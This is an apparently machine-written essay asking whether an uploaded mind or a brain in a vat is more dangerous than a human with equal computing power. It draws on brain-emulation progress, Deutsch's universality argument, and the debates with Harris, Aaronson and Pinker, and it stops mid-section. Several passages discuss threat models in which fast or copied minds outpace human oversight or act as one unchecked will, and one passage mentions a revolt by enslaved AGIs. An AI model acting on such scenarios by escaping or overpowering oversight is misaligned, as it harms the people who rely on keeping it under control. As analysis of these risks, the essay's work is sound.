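# Whether an Uploaded Mind or a Brain in a Vat Is More Dangerous Than a Human With Equal Computing Power

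## The minds being compared and what counts as a danger

Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, is a proposed technique for running a particular person's mind as software. Engineers would map the person's brain in enough detail to write a program that thinks and acts as that person would. The safety question is whether an uploaded mind would be more dangerous to other people than an ordinary human with the same computing power. If it would not, an upload calls for the same precautions as any person with a very large computer. Otherwise, some feature of the upload itself needs attention, whatever the size of the machine. The safety question also applies to a living brain that machines sustain outside its body.

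### The three cases

The *equipped human* in this comparison is an ordinary person with a normal body who uses outside computers through a screen, a keyboard and speech. The computers can be arbitrarily powerful, but the person can receive information from them only through the eyes and ears, and can instruct them only by hand or voice.

A *brain in a vat* is a living brain outside its body, with machines that supply its inputs and carry out its outputs. The vat here is a literal device, unlike in the sceptical puzzle, discussed by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, about whether people could know that they were not such brains. The brain senses and acts through *peripherals*, such as cameras, robot arms or a network connection. It may also have *co-processors*, computers that do part of its thinking and return the result directly to it. These would connect through a far more thorough version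 of the brain–computer interfaces that surgeons have begun to implant in paralysed patients.

An *upload* has no living tissue. It differs from a clever imitation because it is an emulation of a brain rather than a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means that work, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or say that there was none.

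The distinction matters for safety because an upload is reassuring mainly for being a known person. People who trusted the original have some reason to trust the emulation in a situation new to both. They have much less reason to trust the diary model in that situation, since it learned only what the diarist happened to write down.

### Three meanings of "equal computing power"

The phrase "the same computing power" can mean at least three things, and the answer to the safety question changes with the meaning.

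Equal computing power can mean equal hardware, with each side getting the same machines. The usual measure is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second on numbers in a form of scientific notation. But according to Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, memory and the speed at which data can reach the processors matter just as much, because processors without data sit idle. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s seemed plausible, and Carlsmith put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These figures are estimates of how much would probably suffice to match the brain's performance, rather than measurements of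 the brain's own computing power.

Running a model of every neuron seems to take more computing power. On the website for their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running one at human scale needs about 10^19 FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The processing figure is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate, but Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to match the brain's performance, which may require much less biological detail.

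Because of this gap, an equipped human given the hardware that one upload needs would, by Carlsmith's central estimate, have enough computing power to do the work of 10,000 brains, provided that someone had written software that used it that efficiently. Without such software, the human would waste most of the capacity, while the upload would use all of it for thinking. Equal hardware therefore leaves open which is more dangerous, and the answer depends a good deal on how much use each mind can make of the same machine.

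In a second sense, equal computing power means that the person can think as fast as the upload and remember as much. A screen and keyboard cannot provide this, so the equality has to come from some further technology or be assumed. This is the relevant sense for the universality argument, the physicist David Deutsch's claim that all thinking minds can think the same thoughts and differ only in speed and memory. If the person and the upload are equal in this sense, most differences in thinking power disappear, but an operator can still copy, save, alter or switch off the upload because it is software.

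The third meaning is equal results, where each side can accomplish whatever the other can, however much hardware each needs. This definition rules out any difference in ability, including differences that come from copying. If an upload is still more dangerous, the reason must be its motives, how well other people can restrain it, or who else can get hold of it.

Of the three, equal hardware is the best basis for a worked example because it is the only one that leaves the question of ability open at the start, and it is the closest to something a regulator could measure.

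### A budget of 1,000 brains

Let one *brain-equivalent* be the computation needed to run one human mind at normal speed, and suppose that somebody has 1,000 of these to spend. On the website's estimate that comes to about 10^22 FLOP/s. A living brain, in a skull or in a vat, uses up one unit of the budget. There are four ways to spend it:

| Arrangement | Thinking done in one calendar year | Likely bottleneck |
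|---|---|---|
| (a) A person with 999 units of outside computer | One year of human thought, plus whatever the machines produce | Reading, typing and speech |
| (b) A brain in a vat wired to 999 units | One year of human thought, plus whatever the machines produce | The link between neurons and machines |
| (c) One upload at 1,000 times normal speed | 1,000 years of thought in a single mind | Waiting for the outside world |
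| (d) 1,000 copies of one upload at normal speed | 1,000 years of thought, one year in each mind | Dividing the work and agreeing on it |

The years of thought in the last two rows are *subjective time*, time as the running mind experiences it. The fast upload experiences about six weeks in one hour of clock time.

Those two rows contain the same total amount of human thought, but one describes a person who has had a thousand years to work on a problem alone, while the other describes something like a mid-sized company whose staff all began with the same memories and opinions. They also make different demands on hardware. The fast upload needs the memory of one brain, with data moving through it 1,000 times faster than normal. The copies, once their experiences have diverged, may need up to 1,000 times the memory, or one to three million terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory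 and the links between processors as the main hardware limits on large brain models, so a machine built for one arrangement might handle the other badly. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate for the processing available, and the example needs the same assumption.

The first two rows look identical in the middle column, so any difference between the person and the vat brain has to come from the wiring or the missing body.

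### What makes a difference matter for safety

A difference between an upload and a person is relevant to safety if it changes what the mind can do, what it wants, whether other people can check what it is doing or deter it, or who can misuse it. Many differences, such as the fact that an upload does not eat, change none of these.

The danger a bank employee poses depends on several separate factors. Skill and access determine how much the employee could steal. Most employees would not want to steal, and auditors and the prospect of prison restrain many of those who would. Even an honest employee may be a danger if a criminal can blackmail them or obtain their password. This last risk is greater with an upload, because a thief might steal the uploaded mind itself.

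A *special danger* is one that remains after the human has been given the same computing power. Suppose the vat brain could empty the bank's accounts because its 999 units run excellent software for breaking into networks. That danger would be serious but not special, because the person at the keyboard could run the same software. If the vat brain could empty the accounts only because its direct link let it react to the bank's defences faster than any typist, the danger would be special, at least until someone gave the typist an automated program that reacted just as fast.

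The definition measures danger relative to a human with equal computing power, and a person commanding 10^22 FLOP/s is already a cause for concern. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) considered the human brain as a model for safe artificial intelligence. They conceded that humans wage war, favour their own groups and can be manipulated, and that a naive copy of the brain's architecture would reproduce these faults along with the virtues. An upload with ordinary human vices is therefore no more dangerous than the human it is compared with, unless its situation makes those vices worse or harder to restrain.

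The upload can also be less dangerous than the human, because its operator may be able to pause it or inspect its records, which nobody can do to a person at a desk. The definition holds computing power fixed, so it leaves out any danger that comes simply from having more computing power in the world. That danger may well be large, but it is the same for all four arrangements.

### How far the technology has come

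Nobody has uploaded a human being, so claims about how an upload would behave rest on argument and on analogy, mainly with people, ordinary software and models of much smaller brains.

Building an emulation takes three kinds of work, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as a loop. Researchers first record neurons firing in a living animal. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it. They photograph the slices and trace every connection to produce a wiring diagram, or *connectome*. Modellers then build a network with the same wiring and adjust its settings until its activity resembles the recordings. They test it on recordings they held back, or connect it to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. If the model and the animal differ, the model lacks something, and the researchers collect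 more data.

The recordings are necessary because wiring alone does not determine how strongly one neuron affects another, or how a cell responds to its inputs. Recording is also the weakest part of the process. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Wiring diagrams have advanced further. Researchers have complete ones for adult fruit flies, whose brains contain about 140,000 neurons. The largest dense reconstruction for the mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest for humans is a piece of similar size, less than a millionth of the brain, in which researchers have fully checked 104 neurons.

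The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more, since mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Researchers have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, though they did not emulate any particular person's brain. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, one of the report's authors, describes a 2024 experiment at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of normal speed, which would take about ten hours to run. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 connections,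 a fifth to a tenth of what it should have. The fast upload in the example would need the correct wiring and would have to run 120,000 times faster than this simulation.

The most publicised recent result came in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, but its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more modest result. The team joined a published model of the fly's brain, built from the connectome, to a published model of its body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, computes the brain model's response, and passes the activity of a few output neurons to the body. For example,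 one pair of neuron types controls steering and another sets forward speed.

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body. Eon used only a few of them and set by hand how strongly each affects movement. Separate controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking, and the brain model steers them. The visual system is connected but has little influence on behaviour so far. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

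The absence of learning may be the most important gap for judging danger. A human brain model with the same limitation could not form a lasting memory of a conversation and would have trouble carrying out any plan that took longer than a few moments.

Critics also questioned whether the fly's wiring explains its behaviour at all. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the connection between them, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thinks a random network connected in the way Eon did it might walk too, and that Eon has not published enough detail for anyone to check. The Transmitter reports that Eon joined the parts using reinforcement learning, which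 is training by trial and error, while Eon describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. In either case, the walking is weak evidence about the brain model. The feeding and grooming are better evidence, because the brain model had already reproduced those responses without a body.

Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Shiu is also an author of the 2025 report, which discloses his shares in the company. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, said he had warned the company against claiming an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, proposes checking whether the neurons inside the model reproduce known biological patterns. That test seems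 right, and it matters more for people. An upload that merely behaved like its original under examination could be a simulation in the diary sense, and we would not know how it would behave elsewhere.

Forecasts of when a human brain will be emulated vary by most of a century. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 about emulations whose behaviour would be indistinguishable from the original's. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of emulating a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10% chance of emulating a human by 2075. The median estimate of the probability that a well-preserved brain would contain enough information for an emulation was 40%, rising to 62% if researchers could also record from the brain's cells while it was alive.

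Schons expects the first human emulation within "the next few decades", and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar timescale. Both estimates come from people close to the work, who know the recent advances best but also have the most reason for enthusiasm. The survey has limits too, since only about one in thirteen of the scientists who received the invitation replied, and they did so before some of the progress that changed Schons's mind. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with proofreading costs in the billions of dollars. Schons now thinks that five years and $100 million could be enough. The survey's date for humans is probably too late if respondents saw mapping as the main obstacle, but much less so if they doubted that a map would be sufficient.

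Other kinds of digital mind may well arrive before uploads. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about conscious computer systems for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They warn that the sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. The median respondent thought it 88% likely that a brain simulation could in principle be conscious, the highest figure for any kind of system. Yet the median estimate that the first conscious computer system would be a brain simulation was only 15%, against 50% for a machine-learning system. An upload need not be conscious to be dangerous, so the 88% figure matters little for safety, but which system comes first affects the comparison directly. If machine-learning systems with human abilities arrive before uploads do, the person with 999 units of outside computer will be able to run them,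 and an upload will have to be compared with a much more capable human.

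## The argument that equal computing power means equal danger

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks that artificial minds would be dangerous only in the ways that people are. He usually argues this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that thinks as people do rather than one that performs a set task. He ruled out superhuman minds in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In the interview *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (February 2026), he still defended the view that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans do.

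His shortest statement of the case is in an essay. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, called it a fallacy to think AGIs uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware, since the same technology will speed up human thought. People have used technology to help them think, he pointed out, ever since they invented writing and tallying. With the steps filled in from the rest of the essay and from his interviews, the argument runs as follows:

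1. Thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out the computations of any other computer, and the human brain is a universal computer.
3. So minds differ in what they can think only because they differ in speed and memory.
4. Technology can equalise both speed and memory.
5. What makes a person dangerous is their ideas, their upbringing and the weapons they can get hold of.
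6. So a mind on better hardware poses no danger that a person with the same technology does not also pose.

A universal computer can perform any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Such computers are common. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gave the chip in his washing machine as an example.

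In Sana's podcast *The beginning of infinity*, which shares its title with his book, Deutsch argues that the brain is also a universal computer. A person can work through the steps of a universal computer by mental arithmetic, so the brain can compute at least as much as the machine. It cannot compute more, because no physical object can. That claim rests on Deutsch's own work, which showed that a single universal quantum computer could do whatever any quantum computer could. An ordinary computer can calculate the same functions, though sometimes far more slowly.

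The argument's conclusion is only that better hardware creates no special danger, not that AGIs are safe. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), Deutsch told the writer Sam Harris that humans are dangerous, that AGIs are equally dangerous, and that people might end the whole human project by misusing knowledge just once.

### Why the argument fits uploads

Deutsch's argument needs fewer assumptions for an upload than for an AGI. To show that an AGI would have the same range of thoughts as a human, he relies on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Deutsch infers that anything that thinks must do so in fundamentally the same way. A critic can reject that inference for a program written from scratch. But an upload reproduces a brain that already worked this way, so from the start it can think whatever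 the original could have.

Upbringing is also less of a risk with an upload than with a new AGI. Deutsch compares a new AGI to a teenager, who starts with the surrounding society's culture and may then depart from it. An upload has already grown up, and its friends and colleagues have had decades to form an opinion of it.

Some philosophers dispute that thinking is computation. If they are right, and running a model of a brain does not produce thought, there is little reason to fear an upload as a mind. It is a complicated program, and any danger depends on what it does.

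The premise that technology can equalise speed and memory fits uploads less well. An operator can speed up an upload by moving it to a faster machine, which is impossible with a living brain. A person could most surely match an upload's speed by becoming one, but then both sides of the comparison would be uploads. Many people would presumably decline, since the mapping destroys the brain.

### Computing a thought and understanding it

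Universality concerns what a machine can compute, and it does not obviously bring understanding. Suppose a person worked through an upload's program by hand, at one arithmetic operation per second. If each second of a human mind takes an estimated 10^19 operations, working through one second of the upload's experience would take more than 300 billion years, over twenty times the age of the universe. At the end the person would have a correct list of numbers but no idea what the upload had been thinking about. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any of them.

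Another difficulty is that a true universal computer has unlimited memory, while a person can keep only so much in mind at once. People may never understand some ideas, however long they study them, because the ideas have too many parts to grasp together. People also can't erase a brain and load another program into it, so if evolution built in certain ways of seeing the world, they may be stuck with them.

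Deutsch replies that people extend their minds with tools. He likes a remark he credits to Einstein, that Einstein and his pencil were cleverer than Einstein alone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, drew out a more ambitious version of this argument. Suppose love, or mathematical insight, depends on a special part of the brain, and somebody is born without it. That part would have affected the rest of the brain only by passing electrical signals and altering the levels of certain chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, and the person could then feel love or have the insight.

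If thinking is computation, this seems right for a person with the device in their head. It does not follow that someone reading the device's output on a screen would gain the same insight, and the equipped human has only the screen. Deutsch's reply therefore supports equating uploads with people who have very good implants, not with equipped humans.

Patel also questioned whether all humans can understand the same things. He said that between 21% and 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which means they cannot total a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thought that they could in principle, unless they had brain damage. He said the cause had to be "software", meaning what they had learned and wanted to learn, because so many people were affected. He compared them to his friend Brett Hall, who would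 like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of it, but will never want it enough to put in the work.

Patel replied that identical twins who grow up in different families have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. He took that as a sign of inherited hardware, and added that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Deutsch countered that correlations are everywhere and that studies cannot control for everything. He suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that twins share and treat both children in a way that raises or lowers their scores.

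Patel made the stronger case. Deutsch's explanation could be true, but he had no evidence for it, and he conceded that his software theory explained the twin results no better than the hardware theory did. He even guessed that surgeons could give an ape a fully human mind by rewiring its neurons, despite its much smaller memory.

But the dispute about IQ matters little for uploads, because an upload and its original begin with the same brain and therefore the same limits. The example of Hall matters more. Deutsch grants that a person can be capable of learning something and never learn it. Someone negotiating in Beijing next week needs to know whether Hall speaks Mandarin, and knowing that he could learn it doesn't help much.

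### Whether people would keep up

Deutsch's premise is that technology *can* equalise speed and memory, but his conclusion that better hardware creates no special danger requires that it *will*, and soon enough to matter.

Harris objected that if AGIs are like teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents, leaving them to scheme for a week gives them 20,000 years. Deutsch replied that before the teenagers are 20,000 years ahead they will be 10,000 ahead, and before that 5,000. At some point, he said, they will be one year ahead and will want to bring their parents along. He thought that even when the teenagers were five years ahead, people could adopt their better ideas and talk them out of the worse ones.

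A mind running at a million times normal speed does five years of thinking in less than three minutes. The fast upload in the running example, at 1,000 times normal speed, needs just under two days. In that time people could notice that something had changed, but they probably could not absorb and debate five years of someone else's thinking.

Deutsch's second answer is more important. He said that before anyone can build a mind that outpaces humans within minutes, somebody will have built one that does so over years, and people will be able to add the same technology to their own brains, so the gap would never open.

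This depends on which inventions arrive first. Harris asked what would happen if building a superhuman mind turned out to be easier than connecting one to a brain. Once engineers have an upload running at normal speed, running it 1,000 times faster might need no new discovery, only more and better-connected computers, while linking a living brain to those computers is a separate research project. However, a civilisation that can upload people must already know a great deal about neurons, which should help it build implants. The implants would still have to work in living tissue that fires at its own pace. The section on the brain in a vat covers how far an implant could speed up a person's thinking.

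Deutsch thought Harris's ordering implausible, but he supposed for the sake of argument that it might happen by bad luck. In that case, he said, the difference between people and the new minds would be like the difference between people today and their descendants 20,000 years from now. Those descendants' values would seem alien and perhaps horrible today, and much of modern life might likewise horrify people from 20,000 years ago. Harris objected that the change would happen to people who are alive now. That objection seems decisive for safety, because a mind can harm a person even if later generations would approve of its values.

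Harris then asked whether any deep principle ruled out his nightmare scenario, and Deutsch said no. Deutsch distinguished what must be true from what is achievable "if we play our cards right". The universality of computation is a claim of the first kind, but the prediction that people will keep pace is of the second, so an argument that needs both can be no more certain than that prediction.

Unequal access to technology is a separate problem from uploading. If one rich person owns 1,000 brain-equivalents of computing power and the neighbours own none, the neighbours have reason to worry whether or not the owner is an upload.

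### A thousand years with the same thoughts available

Deutsch agrees that speed is useful. He told Sana that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will do ten times as much thinking, though an astronomer who has to wait three years for data from a satellite will still wait three years. He added that existing humans can have this advantage too, because "a human can have a fast computer".

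But the human and the upload would "have" a fast computer in different senses. An upload thinks on the machine, so a machine 1,000 times faster gives it 1,000 times as much thought, while a person using that machine still thinks at the old speed. In the same interview, Deutsch estimated that language models had helped him write perhaps twice as fast. Better software could raise that figure enormously, especially if it took over whole projects, but the machine would then be doing most of the thinking.

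The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, imagined an uploaded Einstein to show how much speed alone could do. The upload is a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Einstein's brain that runs 1,000 times faster than the original. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would have the thoughts Einstein would have had in a millennium at his peak. Aaronson then added other sped-up geniuses and thousands of copies, and suggested that such minds would soon be the main intellectual force on earth, leaving ordinary humans little to do except understand the results and put them into practice. None of these minds has a thought Einstein could not have had, so the scenario is compatible with Deutsch's claim about the range of human thought.

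Pinker was not persuaded. He argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching 1,000 times faster barely helps. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of candidates, for example, a search that is 1,000 times faster can cover only about ten more units in the same time. A scientist has to know where to look, and Einstein, who called for a world government in the early 1950s, did not know where to look in politics. Pinker also thought that experiments would hold a fast scientist back.

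Aaronson replied that the example already includes Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before adding the speed. This answers Pinker on the comparison with a human. If an upload and its original are equally good at knowing where to look, they face the same exponential search, and the upload covers 1,000 times as much of it in the same time. Pinker's argument does limit the upload's lead. Ten extra units of complexity may matter a great deal in one field and very little in another.

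In *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) more bluntly attacked the claim in Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans and AIs will be equal "in every important sense". Replying to an anonymous reader below his post, he argued that one side could have an army of robots and the other could not, and that this difference would be important. He added that if universality protected people from losing, he could never lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen.

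The reader objected that Deutsch had never said robots could not wipe out humanity. That is fair, and Deutsch could say that Carlsen wins because he knows more about chess. But someone worried about safety wants to know who would win, and Häggström is right that a shared capacity for understanding does not determine the winner. An upload that has studied a bank's security for 1,000 years will know more about it than the bank's staff, even if the staff could have understood everything the upload learned.

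### Ideas, upbringing and weapons

The remaining premise is that danger comes from bad ideas. When John Horgan asked Deutsch what worried him most, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he named weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. His remedy is to bring people up as members of an open society. He told Walker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, which would be about 80 people worldwide. He thought that the makers of AGIs could achieve an even lower rate if they took the problem seriously, and that the most likely cause of disaster was a revolt by enslaved AGIs.

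The fact that hardware does not change anyone's ideas by itself is a good reason not to assume that an upload would turn hostile. It is a weaker reason to think hardware irrelevant, because finding, building or stealing a weapon takes thought. Deutsch told Sana that in most of the universe large, energetic things push small ones around, but that knowledge reverses this relation, as when a person with a stone axe brings down a tree many times their weight. If knowledge gives people this kind of power, then a mind that can gain knowledge 1,000 times faster can also gain power faster, at least where it does not have to wait for experiments.

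Deutsch wrote in the 2019 essay that the more a person's creativity is forced into a single obsession, the worse that person becomes at dealing with unexpected difficulties. A fanatical upload would then be a poor strategist, and so less dangerous. He may be partly right, but a fanatic with centuries of subjective time can succeed despite being inefficient.

In an earlier essay, *Creative blocks*, Deutsch observed that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and could do enormous harm by turning to evil. He wrote that the battle between good and evil ideas will continue whatever hardware it runs on. His point about productivity is perhaps his best reply to the problem of speed, since it implies that societies have long lived with people who have a thousandfold advantage. But exceptional people are usually exceptional in one line of work, and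 they grow old and need others to carry out their plans. An upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would have its advantage in everything it thought about, though it too might need help from others to act.

### A thousand people with one will

The writer Elliot Temple defends Deutsch's view. The reader who argued with Häggström quoted Temple as saying that an AGI on a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a human brain would be very roughly as good as 1,000 people working on something. Temple meant this to be reassuring, since the world already contains many groups of 1,000 people and most of them are harmless.

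Deutsch would give a lower figure if the extra hardware were used to run copies of one mind. When Sana's interviewers asked him whether a billion minds of his quality would be a massive advantage for humanity, he answered that two might be an advantage. He cited the economists' law of comparative advantage, under which people gain from working together because they are good at different things. A billion identical minds would all want the same job. He also expects copying to be rare, because each copy needs its own hardware. He was more enthusiastic about one mind living two lifetimes in a row, which he compared to immortality. By his reasoning, the 1,000 copies in the running example are worth much less than 1,000 different people, and the single fast upload may well be worth more than the copies.

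Variety does help with invention, but many harmful projects mainly need trustworthy workers. Thieves who want to watch 1,000 bank employees for a year need 1,000 watchers who will not talk to the police, and those watchers do not need different perspectives. Copies of an uploaded mind would also become less alike as they learned different skills.

Whatever the right exchange rate, Temple's comparison leaves out how groups of people behave. A company of 1,000 people has employees who disagree with a plan, ask for more money, or report the boss. This friction is a large part of why such groups are usually harmless. A single fast upload has no colleagues to object. Copies of one upload may come to disagree, but they start with the same loyalties and the same view of whether the plan is justified.

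If one person in 100 million is dangerous, as Deutsch guesses, a random group of 1,000 people has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a dangerous one, who would have 999 colleagues who could notice and object. If the group is instead 1,000 copies of one random person, the chance falls to 1 in 100 million, but then all 1,000 are dangerous. The average number of dangerous minds is the same either way. So the copies are safer if a single bad actor can do nearly all the damage, and more dangerous if the damage depends on many people cooperating in secret. The calculation assumes people are chosen at random, which is optimistic because anyone who sets out to acquire 1,000 brain-equivalents is already unusual.

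A human with the same computing power also has a 1 in 100 million chance of being dangerous, so any special danger from the upload must come from what it can achieve with the same bad intentions. If Temple is right, a malicious upload can use the equivalent of 1,000 obedient people. A malicious human with the same machines can do the same only if the software on them can do the work of 1,000 people. Temple offered his figure to argue against special fears of AGI, but it supports equal danger only when the human also has very capable software.

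### Rao's argument from experience

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao reached a conclusion about artificial intelligence like Deutsch's, but without relying on universality. Rao accepts ordinary fears about the technology, such as killer drones or misread X-rays, as familiar engineering risks. He rejects any special fear of machines with "super" versions of human traits such as intelligence or intention. He thinks these fears are too confused to be true or false.

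Rao thinks a special fear of a machine makes sense only under two conditions. First, there must be something it is like to be the machine, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who used it to describe the inner experience of a bat. Second, the machine must have a richer engagement with reality than humans do. Rao complains that people who fear AI argue about the second condition and skip the first. He says they take a measurable quantity, such as how many moves ahead a program can look, and extend it into a general power that nobody has defined. He notes that a printed bus timetable arguably looks 1,000 moves ahead.

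This does not carry over to uploads. Rao himself considered a salamander whose neurons someone gradually replaces with silicon circuits that do the same job. He found no good reason why its experience must disappear, and granted that it might survive. He also suggested that experience develops in beings that have bodies and a place in the world. An upload of an adult human would have decades of memories of such a life, which makes it about the best candidate for machine experience anyone has proposed.

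His second condition is also easier to satisfy with an upload. Saying that an upload runs 1,000 times faster means that a particular person's thoughts arrive 1,000 times sooner. It doesn't require extrapolating from a chess score to a godlike intellect. One of Rao's readers raised nearly this case when he or she asked about machines that run essentially the same algorithms as the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, but 100 times faster and able to copy themselves instantly. Rao put the chance of building an AI that deserved special fear at about the chance of discovering that ghosts are real. His reasons for that estimate concern systems that have never lived in the world, unlike von Neumann, who lived for 53 years.

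## A brain in a vat wired to peripherals and co-processors

In *Where Am I?* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a comic story about living as a brain in a vat. The Pentagon asks him to recover an atomic warhead stuck a mile beneath Tulsa. The warhead gives off radiation that harms only brain tissue, so surgeons in Houston remove his brain, keep it alive in a tank and replace each severed nerve with a radio link. His body then travels to Tulsa while his brain controls it from Houston. Underground, the links fail one at a time. He loses his hearing, his voice, the use of his right hand and then his sight, which leaves him a disembodied mind in Houston.

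Until the radio links between his brain and body fail, the man in Dennett's story knows what he knew before, wants what he wanted and thinks at the same speed. Alcohol no longer makes him drunk, because it never reaches his brain, and he can barely follow a moving object with his eyes when his brain and body are more than a few miles apart. Dennett exaggerated the effect of distance. A radio signal crosses five miles in under 30 millionths of a second, and it would have to travel nearly 4,000 miles to add as much delay as the nerves between brain and hand already do.

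The story does raise one safety problem, which is that a person whose brain and body are in different places may be hard to punish. Suppose Dennett robs a bank in California while his brain stays in Texas. If California jails the body, the brain remains comfortable in Texas, and if Texas locks up the brain, the body can still flee to Rio. A vat brain with a supply of robots would have even less reason to fear losing a body. But anyone who flies a drone from a desk is also safe from harm at the scene, so this danger is not unique to vat brains. A vat brain may even be easier to deter, since it cannot run away and the police can cut its links.

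In *The second-body problem*, the blogger dkl9 (2025) imagined a brain in a vat running several bodies at once, one of them a drone. But dkl9 added that if tools can be part of a mind, it matters little whether a brain controls a robot through electrodes or a handheld controller.

### Whether a computer on a desk can be part of a mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that tools can be part of a mind. Their parity principle says that if we would call a process thinking without hesitation if it happened inside the head, it is also thinking when it happens outside.

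Clark and Chalmers applied the test to the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit into gaps. Players need about a second to turn a shape in their imagination, but only about three-tenths of a second to turn it on the screen by pressing a button, including two-tenths to choose the button. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The computer on the desk does the same work for the same purpose, so they concluded that its work counts too.

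Their more contentious example, as the philosopher Brie Gertler recounts, is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down in a notebook what most people would memorise. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto has a belief about a museum's address even before he looks it up, just as other people have beliefs they are not currently thinking about. They required that Otto always have the notebook with him, be able to consult it easily, and trust what he reads there without checking.

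If they are right, the equipped human's mind in the running example already includes the 999-unit computer, and wiring that computer to the brain only changes where the two connect.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the best-known critics of the extended mind theory, object that something can be connected to a mind without being part of it. They also argue that thoughts have meaning in themselves, while marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed how to read them. O'Regan, in a doctoral thesis on the subject, thought this second point could not settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his thinking or merely makes it possible, and that the debate had stagnated as a result.

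A different objection seems more damaging. A critic can run the test in reverse and say that if a notebook on a desk is not thinking, then a notebook inside the skull is not thinking either. We can't choose between the two versions without first deciding whether minds can extend beyond the head, which is the question the test was meant to answer.

This dispute matters less for safety than for philosophy, because both sides agree that Otto gets to the museum. Likewise, a burglar with a laptop can do the same harm whether or not the laptop is part of the burglar's mind. The parity principle is useful here because it requires the outside process to do the same job as the inside one. Wiring a computer to a brain adds danger only if the computer does its job better through a wire than through a screen, in which case it might add a good deal.

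### How fast a person can use a direct link

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their example is a skilled typist who types 120 words per minute. At five letters per word, that is ten keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The eyes take in information about 100 million times as fast.

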